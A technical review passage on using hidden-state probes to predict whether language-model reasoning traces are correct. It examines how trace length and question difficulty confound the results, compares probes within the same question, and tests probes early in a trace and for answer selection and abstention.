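Suppose uncertainty causes errors, and a probe that measures it perfectly predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.80. Suppose also that trace length equals this uncertainty plus random noise. The table assumes bell-shaped distributions and equal numbers of correct and wrong traces.

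| | Length tracks uncertainty loosely | Length tracks uncertainty closely |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of length | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Increment | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Within-length AUROC | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| AUROC of the residual | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The probe is the same in both columns. It looks worse in the second only because length is a better measure of uncertainty there.

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, try to remove only the misleading part of length. They regress an uncertainty score on output length and keep the residual. That is enough for translation, where they found that quality hardly depends on length. Quality did depend on length for grade-school mathematics and for summaries, so there they also fit quality to length and put that trend back:

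corrected uncertainty = u − û(N) − q̂(N),

where û and q̂ are the uncertainty and quality that length predicts. The correction is linear, and *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* quotes the researchers' own warning that this may not be enough for multi-step reasoning.

Adding the length trend back to a score makes sense for a working system, which should use length if length helps. It would be a mistake in a test of what a probe adds beyond length, because even a score of pure noise would become noise plus a length baseline, which could predict errors fairly well.

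What a controlled result means therefore depends on why long traces tend to be wrong. Difficulty may be the common cause:

difficulty → length → hidden states → probe score

difficulty → wrong answer

In this case length depends on the question and carries no information about how the attempt went. A positive increment shows that the hidden states predict correctness better than length does. A within-length or residual AUROC above 0.5 shows that the probe also uses information other than length. That information could still be question difficulty, which may affect the hidden states more directly than through length, so only a comparison between attempts at the same question can rule it out. If all the controlled results are at chance and the confidence intervals are narrow, there is no evidence that the probe detects errors. If an intervention on length changes the probe's score, this confirms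 that length has a causal effect on the score.

Uncertainty may be the common cause instead:

uncertainty → length

uncertainty → hidden states → probe score

uncertainty → wrong answer

A positive increment now means that the hidden states carry more information about the uncertainty than length does. If the increment is zero, we can conclude only that a token count works as well in practice. The within-length and residual AUROCs cover only the uncertainty that length misses, so they can't show that the hidden states lack information about the uncertainty that length does capture.

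The intervention is more informative here because it can distinguish a probe that measures uncertainty directly from one that measures length. Padding a trace doesn't change how uncertain the model was when it wrote the original, so the first probe should give roughly the same score and the second should not. The other procedures can't distinguish the two, because both probes lose accuracy when length is held fixed. Ballon and colleagues also found that shorter traces were more often correct, and they suggest that models write more when they are struggling. But they could not control for difficulty, so their result fits either diagram.

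It is also possible that length itself causes errors:

length → wrong answer

length → hidden states → probe score

If length itself causes wrong answers, a probe that detects length is detecting a real cause of failure, and the increment, the within-length AUROC and the residual show only whether it detects other causes too. Testing this explanation requires lengthening the trace and checking whether the model's answer gets worse, not just whether the probe's output changes. In Ballon and colleagues' tests, random tokens changed accuracy by only about four points in either direction. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* compares pairs of concise and wordy traces, and its results also suggest that extra words do little harm. Extra length clearly does harm when it pushes a trace past a token limit.

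Controlling for length can also make a probe that detects uncertainty look weaker than it is. Suppose a trace is long either because the model was uncertain or because the question needs a lot of work, and both lead to errors. Among traces of equal length, those where the model was uncertain will tend to come from questions that need less work. Those questions are easier, so these traces go wrong less often than they otherwise would. Comparing traces of the same length from the same question avoids this problem, but finding enough pairs takes many attempts per question.

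## What probes add on finished traces

At the end of a trace, the hidden state can reflect everything the model tried and, in most cases, the answer it settled on. Surface features are also most informative at that point, because the trace has reached its full length. In the controlled studies that compare the two, probes on hidden states usually score about 0.03 to 0.11 higher in AUROC. This advantage is less certain when the baseline includes question difficulty, and it rarely leads to better final answers.

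### What remains at equal length

Subhnil and colleagues ran the largest test, giving 35,854 hard mathematics problems to two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each model made four attempts of up to about 16,000 tokens at nearly every problem, for a total of 144,000 traces per model. About 20% of the smaller model's answers and 17% of the larger one's were wrong.

Their probe is a small transformer with about 16 million weights. They cut each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and fed the probe the sequence of hidden states from two layers at one token per step. They trained it five times, each on a different split of the problems. Then they used regression to remove from the probe's scores the effects of trace length, difficulty, and three details of the problem and its answer.

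| | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the probe | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| AUROC after regressing out the five variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |
| Share of the above-chance AUROC that remains | 73% | 72% |

The last row is (0.729 − 0.5)/(0.814 − 0.5) for the smaller model, and likewise for the larger. A probe that only counted tokens should have dropped to about 0.5, so this one detects something else as well. But the five variables don't include token probability or backtracking, which can be counted in the text. Either could account for some of what remains. The difficulty ratings came with the datasets, so two problems with the same rating may not be equally hard for Qwen3.

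The software stored some token positions incorrectly, so for about half of the traces, the hidden state meant for the final step came from a previous step, up to 512 tokens too early. This error probably hurt the probe's performance.

*U-Space* instead controls for length by binning. Its experiments cover three larger reasoning models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1) and four benchmarks with 1,000 questions each, from trivia to olympiad mathematics. For each model, benchmark and random seed, the researchers sorted the finished answers into ten equal groups by token count, computed the AUROC inside each group and averaged the results. This lowered the AUROC of trace length alone from 0.686 to 0.524, so the groups were narrow enough to remove nearly all of length's effect.

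The researchers also trained ordinary linear probes on the hidden state at the marker that closes the reasoning. On new questions from the benchmark they were trained on, these probes had average AUROCs of 0.754 to 0.810 across the three models. At equal length, the range was 0.720 to 0.771, so the probes kept about 87% of their above-chance AUROC. This is more than in the Qwen3 study, which makes sense because binning by length does not control for difficulty or answer format.

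These averages are noisier than necessary because a group with only a few wrong answers counts as much as any other.

Controlling for length weakens word counts much more than it weakens the trained probes. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that a count of hedging expressions had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, and 0.474 after the researchers regressed out length. In *U-Space*, the AUROC for a count of distinct uncertainty words fell from 0.559–0.634, depending on the model, to 0.521–0.586. The trained probes therefore capture more than counts of the words on these lists.

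### A score built without correctness labels

*U-Space* is mainly about a score that uses hidden states but needs no training on right and wrong answers.

1. Take published lists of words that express doubt ("ambiguous", "contradictory") and certainty ("doubtless", "conclusive"), and sort them into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
2. For each word, find the direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely to produce that word. This uses an average, over ordinary text, of how small changes in a middle layer affect the last layer.
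3. In each category, subtract the average certainty direction from the average doubt direction. Adjust the four results so that they are perpendicular.
4. At the marker that closes the reasoning, measure how the hidden state lines up with the four directions, and combine the results into one number, A. Pointing away from one kind of doubt can't cancel out pointing towards another.
5. Multiply A by H, the average next-token entropy over the reasoning. The score is A·H, and a higher value predicts a wrong answer.

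The table shows how this score and some of its rivals fared, averaged over the three models and four benchmarks.

| Score | AUROC | AUROC at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR: effect of small random changes to the weights, summed over tokens | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| SentenceSAR: probability and similarity of ten sampled answers | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Feature-Gaps: a trained direction based on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.688 | 0.633 |
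| Highest entropy at any token | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Self-certainty | 0.669 | 0.625 |
| Average entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| A alone | 0.710 | 0.669 |
| A·H | 0.711 | 0.692 |

TokUR fell the most among the competing methods, as expected for a sum over tokens. The highest entropy in a trace also depends on length, as any extreme value does. The complete score lost only 0.018 and ranked first.

The hidden states don't account for all of that stability. A on its own lost about 0.042, nearly three times as much as average entropy. The gap between A·H and average entropy at equal length, about 0.033, is a better measure of what the hidden states add. That comparison is still slightly uneven, because the entropy baseline also covers the final answer while H covers only the reasoning.

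Models also differed widely around the average loss of 0.018. The score fell by 0.048 for Gemma 4 and 0.033 for Qwen3.5 but rose by 0.026 for Magistral 1.1. For Magistral, average entropy also predicted correctness better among traces of equal length, probably because its longer traces had lower average entropy, which made them look more reliable than they were when compared with shorter ones.

To check whether length itself changes the scores, the researchers gave 24 short factual questions to Gemma 4 and filled its reasoning with counting (1, 2, 3 and so on, up to 20,000). They kept the question and answer the same and checked at every length that the answer was still the model's top choice. Scores summed over tokens kept rising. Averages such as mean entropy fell towards the value for the counting itself, which is very low because counting is easy to predict. A changed modestly and then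 levelled off.

This is good evidence that A isn't just a measure of token count. The evidence doesn't extend to the complete score, which includes H, because H falls as the counting goes on. Counting is also very different from the text that makes real traces long.

### The lead over a fitted baseline

Subhnil and colleagues' probe beat boosted trees by 0.035 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.039) for the smaller model and 0.036 (0.032 to 0.040) for the larger. Both leads fall short of the preset margin of 0.05, but with this much data there is little doubt that they are real. The trees' eleven text features include how often the model backtracked or checked its work, where the answer appeared, and the number and average length of sentences.

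Adding the probe's score to the eleven features raised the AUROC by 0.037 for the smaller model and 0.041 for the larger. These gains are close to the probe's leads over the tree baseline, so the features added little information beyond the probe's score. The baseline did not include token probabilities or a difficulty rating, either of which might have narrowed the gap further.

Kirin found larger gains over the baseline, on much smaller samples. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. The probe used the text up to the final-answer line, and the baseline used length and token confidence.

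| Questions | Baseline | Hidden states | Both | Increment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 170 | 0.731 | 0.745 | 0.797 | 0.066 (0.021 to 0.112) |
| Logic, 680 | 0.652 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.111 (0.056 to 0.169) |
| Logic, 599 new | 0.687 | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.095 (0.012 to 0.177) |

The GSM8K row is hard to trust because the low token limit produced many false "wrong" labels and where the text ended depended on the label. The logic rows have sounder labels, but their combined model ended up without the surface features, so the increments are just the hidden states' AUROC minus the baseline's. A model that properly combined the two might have done better.

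Kirin then extended the logic baseline with prompt length and the number of reasoning steps the proof needs. The increment barely changed on the 680 questions, at 0.106 (0.054 to 0.165), but shrank to 0.032 (−0.031 to 0.098) on the 599 new ones. Both sets came from the same generator, and the intervals overlap, so the difference may be chance. Difficulty may explain anywhere from almost none to most of the increment. With another version of the model, the increment over surface features on 900 questions was 0.042 (−0.017 to 0.104), which could reflect a real effect or none.

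The logic baseline also left out answer-token probability. More than half of the answers in one large batch stated the correct conclusion before the cut, so the probe could often read the model's state after it had given an answer. The probe's lead might come partly from detecting the model's confidence in that answer, which the average log-probability of a whole trace barely reflects.

### The same question and a new benchmark

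None of these figures shows whether a probe can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same question. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* includes a small test of this. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of 100 traces, one for each of 100 MATH-500 problems. On 200 other problems, the probe's AUROC was about 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.676 for the probability of the whole text and 0.823 for agreement among five sampled answers. The comparison doesn't include trace length.

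The 0.95 is less reliable than it appears. In a separate analysis of 89 traces from the same model, the last-token probe had an AUROC of 0.800, and the held-out AUROCs for the other models ranged from 0.724 to 0.852.

For the within-question test, the researchers sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for correct and wrong attempts. They report Cohen's d, the difference in average score divided by the pooled standard deviation. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, d corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column gives this AUROC.

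| Model | Problems with both outcomes | d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's performance falls from 0.95 across questions to about 0.65 within them. The study's text reports effects of 0.55 to 0.83, but its table includes one of 0.13 and none above 0.69. For the only reasoning model, in the table's last row, the probe rated wrong attempts slightly higher than correct ones. With 14 problems, that difference is well within chance (p = 0.447) and is weak evidence either way. The study also doesn't control for length within questions, and Hassid and colleagues showed that wrong attempts at the same question tend to be longer.

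A new benchmark is also a hard test for a probe. *U-Space* applied each probe trained on one benchmark, unchanged, to the other three. The mass-mean probe in the table is the simplest kind. Its direction is the average hidden state of wrong answers minus that of correct ones.

| AUROC, then AUROC at equal length | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, same benchmark | 0.810, 0.771 | 0.792, 0.756 | 0.754, 0.720 |
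| Linear probe, other benchmarks | 0.649, 0.591 | 0.659, 0.616 | 0.616, 0.635 |
| Mass-mean probe, other benchmarks | 0.731, 0.673 | 0.687, 0.631 | 0.686, 0.624 |
| A·H, no training | 0.732, 0.684 | 0.743, 0.710 | 0.657, 0.683 |
| Trace length | 0.701, 0.521 | 0.677, 0.527 | 0.678, 0.523 |

On benchmarks other than the one it was trained on, the linear probe ranked answers worse than a token count did in all three models. It still did better than length when the answers compared were equally long, so it had picked up some information beyond length. The probes were trained on only 256 labelled answers, and larger or more varied training data might help. The mass-mean probe was somewhat less accurate than the linear probe on its training benchmark, but its accuracy dropped much less on other benchmarks.

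### Finding the step where a trace went wrong

A probe that located where the reasoning failed would be more useful than one that only flagged the answer as wrong, because the model could go back to that point and try again. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on the wrong traces. They restarted the model from many points in each trace, usually 8 or 16 times per point, and counted how often it still reached the right answer. They defined the failing step as the first one after which this success rate never rises above 10%. Some wrong traces have no such step, because the problem was too hard for the model from the start or the model could still have recovered at the end.

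Failing steps tend to come late, typically 70% to 75% of the way through. The baseline therefore guesses a fixed fraction f of the way along a trace of L steps:

guess = round(f·(L − 1)).

With f = 0.75, the guess for a 21-step trace is step 15. The researchers fitted f on other problems and counted a guess as right if it fell within two steps of the failing step. For the smaller model, they trained a probe to pick out the failing step from the hidden states of the whole trace. For the larger model, they used a probe trained to predict the success rates.

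| Test | Traces | Probe | Length rule | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 2,289 | 46.3% | 46.9% | −0.6 (−2.6 to 1.4) |
| 4B, separately labelled traces | 818 | 42.9% | 44.6% | −1.7 (−4.7 to 1.3) |
| 8B | about 2,900 | 42.9% | 50.3% | −7.4 (no interval) |

No probe beat the length rule in any of the ten training runs on the first set or the five on each of the others. For the smaller model, probes could still have a small advantage, since the runs in each row share the same traces and the intervals allow for one. For the larger model, the length rule was clearly better.

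The one exception was the average of the five probes trained with one setting, which beat the rule by 2.6 points (0.2 to 5.0) on the first set. With the other setting, the average led by 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.0). In individual runs, either the probe or the rule was right, but not both, on about a third of the traces. So the hidden states probably hold some information about the failing step that length lacks, and a method using both might beat either.

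Noise in the labels limits how well any method can do. The separately labelled set has 818 traces with a failing step. The main round of restarts also covered 815 of these, and 84 of the 815 had no failing step in that round. Subhnil and colleagues suspect this noise matters more than the misplaced hidden states.

Another test was whether a classifier could separate problems the model could not solve at all from problems where it went wrong partway through. A classifier on the hidden states did worse than the best baseline without them, scoring 0.580 against 0.618 for the smaller model and 0.646 against 0.666 for the larger. The classifier beat the baseline, with 0.667 and 0.721, only after a transcoder had rewritten the activations as a much longer list of mostly inactive features. The hidden states contained the information, but a simple classifier couldn't extract it directly.

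### Refusing answers

The most direct use of a probe is to withhold the answers it scores as least likely to be correct. Kirin tested this on 614 held-out logic answers from 201 questions. With 70% of the answers kept (roughly 430), accuracy was 92.6% when the ranking used hidden states (about 32 wrong) and 88.4% when it used only surface features (about 50 wrong). Averaged over every possible share of answers kept, using hidden states raised accuracy by 2.9 points (1.4 to 4.6).

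This is the clearest practical benefit in any of these studies, though the surface ranking was a weak baseline. It reached 88.4% accuracy after refusing 30% of answers, but the model got 89% of its parseable answers right on the first 170 questions, so the ranking may have barely helped. The ranking also had no information about the question, so some of the probe's gain could come from refusing hard questions, which a difficulty estimate might do just as well.

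The choice of cutoff matters as much as how well the probe ranks answers. With a cutoff of 50%, Subhnil and colleagues' probe missed about 70% of the smaller model's errors and 78% of the larger one's, despite an AUROC of 0.81 and good calibration. When a model is right more than 80% of the time, a calibrated probe will seldom rate an answer below 50%. Catching most errors requires a much higher cutoff, which produces more false alarms.

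The probe disproportionately caught repairable errors. For the larger model, it missed 47% of the wrong traces from which the model could still have recovered, but about 80% of those on problems beyond the model's ability and about 80% of those with a failing step. A retry would help most with the recoverable traces. A second probe, trained on the restart success rates, tended to score recoverable traces higher than those with a failing step, whereas the original probe scored them lower, so this pattern isn't a fixed property of the hidden states.

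### Choosing among several answers

When a system has several finished attempts at a question, it can return the one the probe scores highest. Kirin's first test of this mostly rewarded avoiding unparseable answers, and a selector using only surface features did as well as the probe. The second test removed that advantage by using four parseable answers for every question. On the 32 held-out questions with both correct and wrong answers, the probe selected a correct one 27 times and the surface features 24 times, compared with an expected 20.7 for random selection. The probe's lead over the surface features was nine percentage points, with an interval from −6 to 25, so 32 questions are too few to tell which selector is better.

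A majority vote is a harder baseline to beat. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses the probe to choose among 12 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random attempt | 56% | 72% |
| Probe's choice | 62% | 70% |
| Majority vote | 75% | 75% |
| At least one correct attempt | 88% | 91% |

With three or eight attempts, the probe again never beat the vote. Its weak within-question scores make this unsurprising.

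The probe's score might still help when combined with how far the attempts agree. Kirin tested this with a probe that reads only the first part of the reasoning, before any answer. The baseline used each finished answer's length, log-probability and entropy, its agreement with the other answers, and facts about the question. Kirin measured the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over all shares of answers kept. Adding the probe changed this average by −0.04 percentage points (−0.14 to 0.05) on 2,376 logic answers and by 0.04 points (−0.03 to 0.10) on 6,514 GSM8K answers, so any improvement is tiny.

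When all the answers to a question agree, a probe has few errors left to find. On the logic task, 1,855 answers matched every other parseable answer to their question, and only 36 of those (2%) were wrong, compared with about a third of the remaining answers. The probe could still rank the 1,855 unanimous answers by correctness with an AUROC of 0.69 (0.60 to 0.77), so it wasn't just predicting agreement.

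A probe that reads the finished trace has more information and might do better against the same baseline, but none of these studies tests this. If such a test gave the same result, probes on finished traces would be worth using mainly in systems limited to one attempt per question.

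## What probes add early in a trace

A probe on finished traces can use differences in length to predict correctness. Cutting every trace to the same length, such as its first 48 tokens, seems to remove that advantage, so a high AUROC at that point looks like strong evidence that the model's hidden states already contain information that predicts whether the answer will be correct.

A probe can still pick up expected length from the hidden states, but question difficulty is a larger problem. After a few tokens, the model has read the whole question and written almost nothing, so most of the differences between hidden states come from the question. Two attempts at the same question often open with the same words, and until their text differs, their hidden states are identical except for rounding, so no probe can distinguish them. An early probe with a high pooled AUROC may therefore be ranking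 questions by difficulty rather than separating correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

### The case for an early signal

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on the first tokens of Qwen3-8B's traces for 1,500 MATH problems, half from the dataset's two easiest levels and half from its two hardest. The model wrote one trace of up to 512 tokens per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. At each of ten cutoff points in the trace, the probe used the last-layer hidden states of the latest four tokens, compressed to at most 128 numbers.

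The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens and stayed at around 0.8 past the hundredth token. A baseline using next-token entropy and prefix length peaked at 0.59, at eight tokens. David concluded that within a few tokens the model has an internal estimate of its chance of answering correctly.

That baseline is very weak. Every prefix has the same length at a given cut, so the baseline amounts to entropy alone, and it has no information about the question. Yet difficulty is built into the dataset: Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. About 73% of the correct answers therefore came from the easy half, compared with 18% of the wrong ones. A score that used only the label "easy" or "hard" would have an AUROC of

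0.5 + (0.73 − 0.18)/2 ≈ 0.77.

David also computed the AUROC separately for each half. At four tokens it was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so the probe does more than tell the two halves apart. But problems within a half still differ in difficulty, and with only one trace per problem, David could not compare attempts at the same problem.

The token limit may also have made length predictive of correctness again. Of the 1,500 traces, 566 were still running at token 512. The success rates imply about 620 wrong answers, so a large share of these could come from traces that ran out of tokens. In that case, the probe would partly be predicting which solutions fit into 512 tokens.

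In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested whether probes could predict early in a trace whether the model would finish reasoning. Their model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrote one trace for each of 200 AIME problems, with a limit of 10,000 tokens. It was right on 90.3% of the problems where it finished reasoning and 6.6% of those where it didn't. Probes at nine points between 50 and 300 tokens predicted which traces would finish with AUROCs of 0.561 to 0.615, on average 0.035 higher than a baseline of entropy, repetition and token count (p = 0.063). The researchers also replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, which makes weak predictors look better. On these problems, the first few hundred tokens revealed little about whether a trace would finish.

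*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* has the same gap as David's study. It reports a first-step AUROC of 0.787 on 89 traces, with an interval of 0.634 to 0.840. The first-step AUROC was 0.686 for the paper's only reasoning model. The paper's within-question comparison used only finished traces, so it doesn't test the first step.

### Predicting correctness without the trace

Bulut measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, using 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 attempts at 91,573 mathematics problems. Each attempt was scored by its leave-one-out pass rate, the share of other attempts at the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt was correct. The score uses neither the trace nor the text of the question, yet its AUROC was 0.873 (0.870 to 0.876), well inside the range of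 published probe scores.

The result also holds outside mathematics. On 64 GPQA-Diamond questions, with 256 attempts at each by Llama-3.3-70B, the same score had an AUROC of 0.917 (0.875 to 0.938).

This score reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.87 with no information about the attempt, so a figure like David's can't establish an early signal by itself. The result doesn't show that any particular probe relies on difficulty. The score also wouldn't work on a new question, because it requires graded attempts at that question.

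### Reconstructing the early probe

To find out what such a probe detects, Bulut repeated the setup on 256 attempts by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at each of 128 MATH problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Bulut obtained the hidden states by feeding the saved text through a compressed copy of the model. The copy's most likely next token matched the saved one 90.6% of the time, so the hidden states are close to the originals but not exact.

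The probe followed David's method, and at four tokens its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to David's 0.84. Bulut then scored the same probe within questions, on the 22 problems that accounted for 94% of the failures. The table gives the failure-weighted results with 95% intervals.

| Tokens read | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 (0.461 to 0.502) |
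| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 (0.467 to 0.526) |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 (0.494 to 0.555) |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 (0.491 to 0.542) |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 (0.468 to 0.526) |

The probe did no better than chance at distinguishing correct from wrong attempts at the same question at any of the ten cuts. Its AUROC of 0.849 came almost entirely from recognising harder problems. Even so, it predicted correctness less well than the success rate of the other attempts at the same question, which had an AUROC of 0.981 on the same data.

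The reconstruction matches the original only at the start. Its probe was close to chance by token 16, while David's still had an AUROC of around 0.8 after a hundred tokens. David attributes the original probe's later decline to easy traces finishing first, which leaves a harder mix of problems. That can't explain the reconstruction's drop, because its set of traces stayed the same up to token 128. Bulut suggests that the latest tokens' hidden states contain less and less information about the question as the model writes.

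It is unclear why the signal lasted longer in David's study. The two studies used different models and problem sets, and the 512-token limit may have made David's labels depend more on length. The within-question result is therefore good evidence about the four-token score but weaker evidence about David's later scores.

### What remained within questions

A probe trained on all questions together may learn how hard each question is and miss a weaker signal about whether a particular attempt is correct. Bulut checked for this after seeing the main results. In the first check, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state, then trained a probe on some problems and tested it on others. The within-question AUROC was 0.490 at four tokens, rose to 0.556 (0.522 to 0.588) at 32, and stayed between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. With shuffled labels, the average AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.54,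 so the peak is probably real but very small.

The second check used a probe trained separately for each problem. At four tokens, the signal was strong in only three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. The model usually solved each of these three problems.

In two of the three problems, the typical wrong attempt was only a sixth to a quarter as long as the typical correct one, because the model sometimes answered with little reasoning. A probe could detect a wrong attempt at these problems from its opening. In the third problem, wrong and correct attempts had similar lengths, so the difference was in their content. But a probe trained on other problems had an AUROC of only 0.33 on this one, which suggests that the difference in content was specific to the problem.

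### The preregistered test

Using a plan fixed in advance, Bulut also tested whether 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens improved on a baseline for Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. The baseline used the problem's human-rated difficulty level, its topic, five simple counts from its text, and which model was answering. The summaries included average entropy, how surprising the chosen tokens were, and how far the hidden state moved between tokens.

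Adding the summaries raised the AUROC on the held-out problems from 0.828 to 0.853, the increment of 0.026 (−0.054 to 0.167) mentioned earlier. For a second outcome, whether fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens usually solved the problem, the summaries lowered the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.785. Bulut later tried four other window lengths, and every interval again included zero.

This is much weaker evidence than the reconstruction. The main test had only 33 traces from 17 problems. The baseline was already perfect on the 16 Gemma traces, so the summaries could not improve on it. On the 17 Ministral traces, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76, but a sample that small can't establish a gain. The 15 summaries also reduce the hidden states to a few measures of size and movement, so the test provides little evidence about a probe that can learn any direction in those states.

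Bulut doesn't rule out that early hidden states sometimes contain information about the attempt. Both experiments with hidden states used small models on mathematics, and results may differ for larger models, other subjects or points where the model has already reached an intermediate answer. Bulut also notes that a probe on the question's hidden states would have been a stronger baseline than features of the question's text.

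### A stronger question-only baseline

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) built such a probe from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They compared it with a word-frequency classifier and the length of the question. The table gives AUROCs averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe predicts whether the majority of five answers is right. For the other two models, it predicts whether a single answer is right.

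| Model | Success rate | Hidden state | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The first row matches the AUROC of David's four-token probe without using any of the trace. The models and datasets differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows how much of an early probe's performance could come from the question. These averages are also noisy because the AIME test set has only 30 problems.

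Human difficulty ratings don't fully capture which questions a particular model tends to get wrong. On a set of contest problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes on the question predicted human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's estimate of the model's success predicted failures better than the human ratings did. An early probe can therefore beat a baseline that contains only a human rating by detecting which questions this model tends to get wrong.

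The baseline for any early probe should therefore include the prompt's hidden state. A linear probe on that state may not be enough for a model that reasons at length. At the high reasoning setting, a small neural network on the same state reached 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe.

An early probe may beat this baseline just because it averages over many tokens and so measures the question's difficulty more accurately than a probe on one token. Only a comparison between attempts at the same question rules this out.

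### An early signal on a logic task

Kirin ran both kinds of test and got a more positive result than Bulut. Each of Kirin's questions gives a few facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe uses hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens, and the test excludes answers in which Kirin's detector found a conclusion by then.

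On the first question set, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, a difference of 0.243 (interval 0.129 to 0.365). This was based on 412 held-out answers, 45 of them wrong. But two features of the question, prompt length and the number of proof steps, together predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.686. Adding them to the baseline reduced the probe's advantage to 0.073 (−0.014 to 0.162).

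Kirin ran that difficulty check after seeing the first result, and so repeated it on a second set of 1,164 questions with the analysis fixed in advance. The baseline now included six features of each question: prompt length, the numbers of proof steps, variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct.

Baselines don't usually include the correct option, since it would be unavailable for a new question, but Kirin included it because the hidden states already contained it. On the first set, when the model answered wrongly, a probe trained to predict the model's choice picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. If the model makes more mistakes when, for example, "unknown" is correct, a correctness probe could use the information about the correct option to predict them.

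| Predictors on the second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states of the first 48 tokens and the prompt | 0.683 |
| Token confidence, question features and those hidden states | 0.734 |
| Token confidence, question features and the end-of-prompt state | 0.709 |
| All of these | 0.758 |

With the question features in the baseline, the increment was 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109), which Kirin calls unresolved. When the baseline included the end-of-prompt state, as Lugoloobi and colleagues' results support, the increment was 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089). That interval just excludes zero, but the interval excluded zero in only 22 of the 31 tie orders. Neither result is firm, because the held-out data had only 59 wrong answers.

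The within-question results are clearer, and difficulty can't explain them. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for token confidence and question features. When Kirin scored every answer with a probe trained on other questions, the probe was right in 71% of 237 pairs (65% to 77%). On the first question set, it was right in 68% of 209 pairs (60% to 76%).

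### The same signal in the text

Kirin also trained three classifiers on the text of the prompt and the first 48 tokens. One uses the frequencies of words and short character sequences. The other two are fine-tuned language models, DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Reader | First set, all questions (AUROC) | Second set, 73 within-question pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | 0.758 | 74% |
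| Word-frequency classifier | 0.641 | 75% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.770 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 62% |

On the second set, a simple word-frequency classifier did as well as the probe at telling correct from wrong attempts at the same question. This signal is therefore already in the words the model has written, and the probe doesn't reveal anything hidden. A study that used only Qwen2.5-1.5B as its text baseline would have reached the opposite conclusion. DeBERTa's 0.770 also depends heavily on which answer Kirin graded.

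The probe's signal on the second set is closely related to timing. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt stated its final answer sooner than the correct one. The probe was right in 76% of those 185 pairs, but in only 52% of the remaining 52 pairs. The answers almost always came after the 48 tokens that the probe used, so it wasn't simply reading them. It was probably detecting signs that the model was about to answer too quickly.

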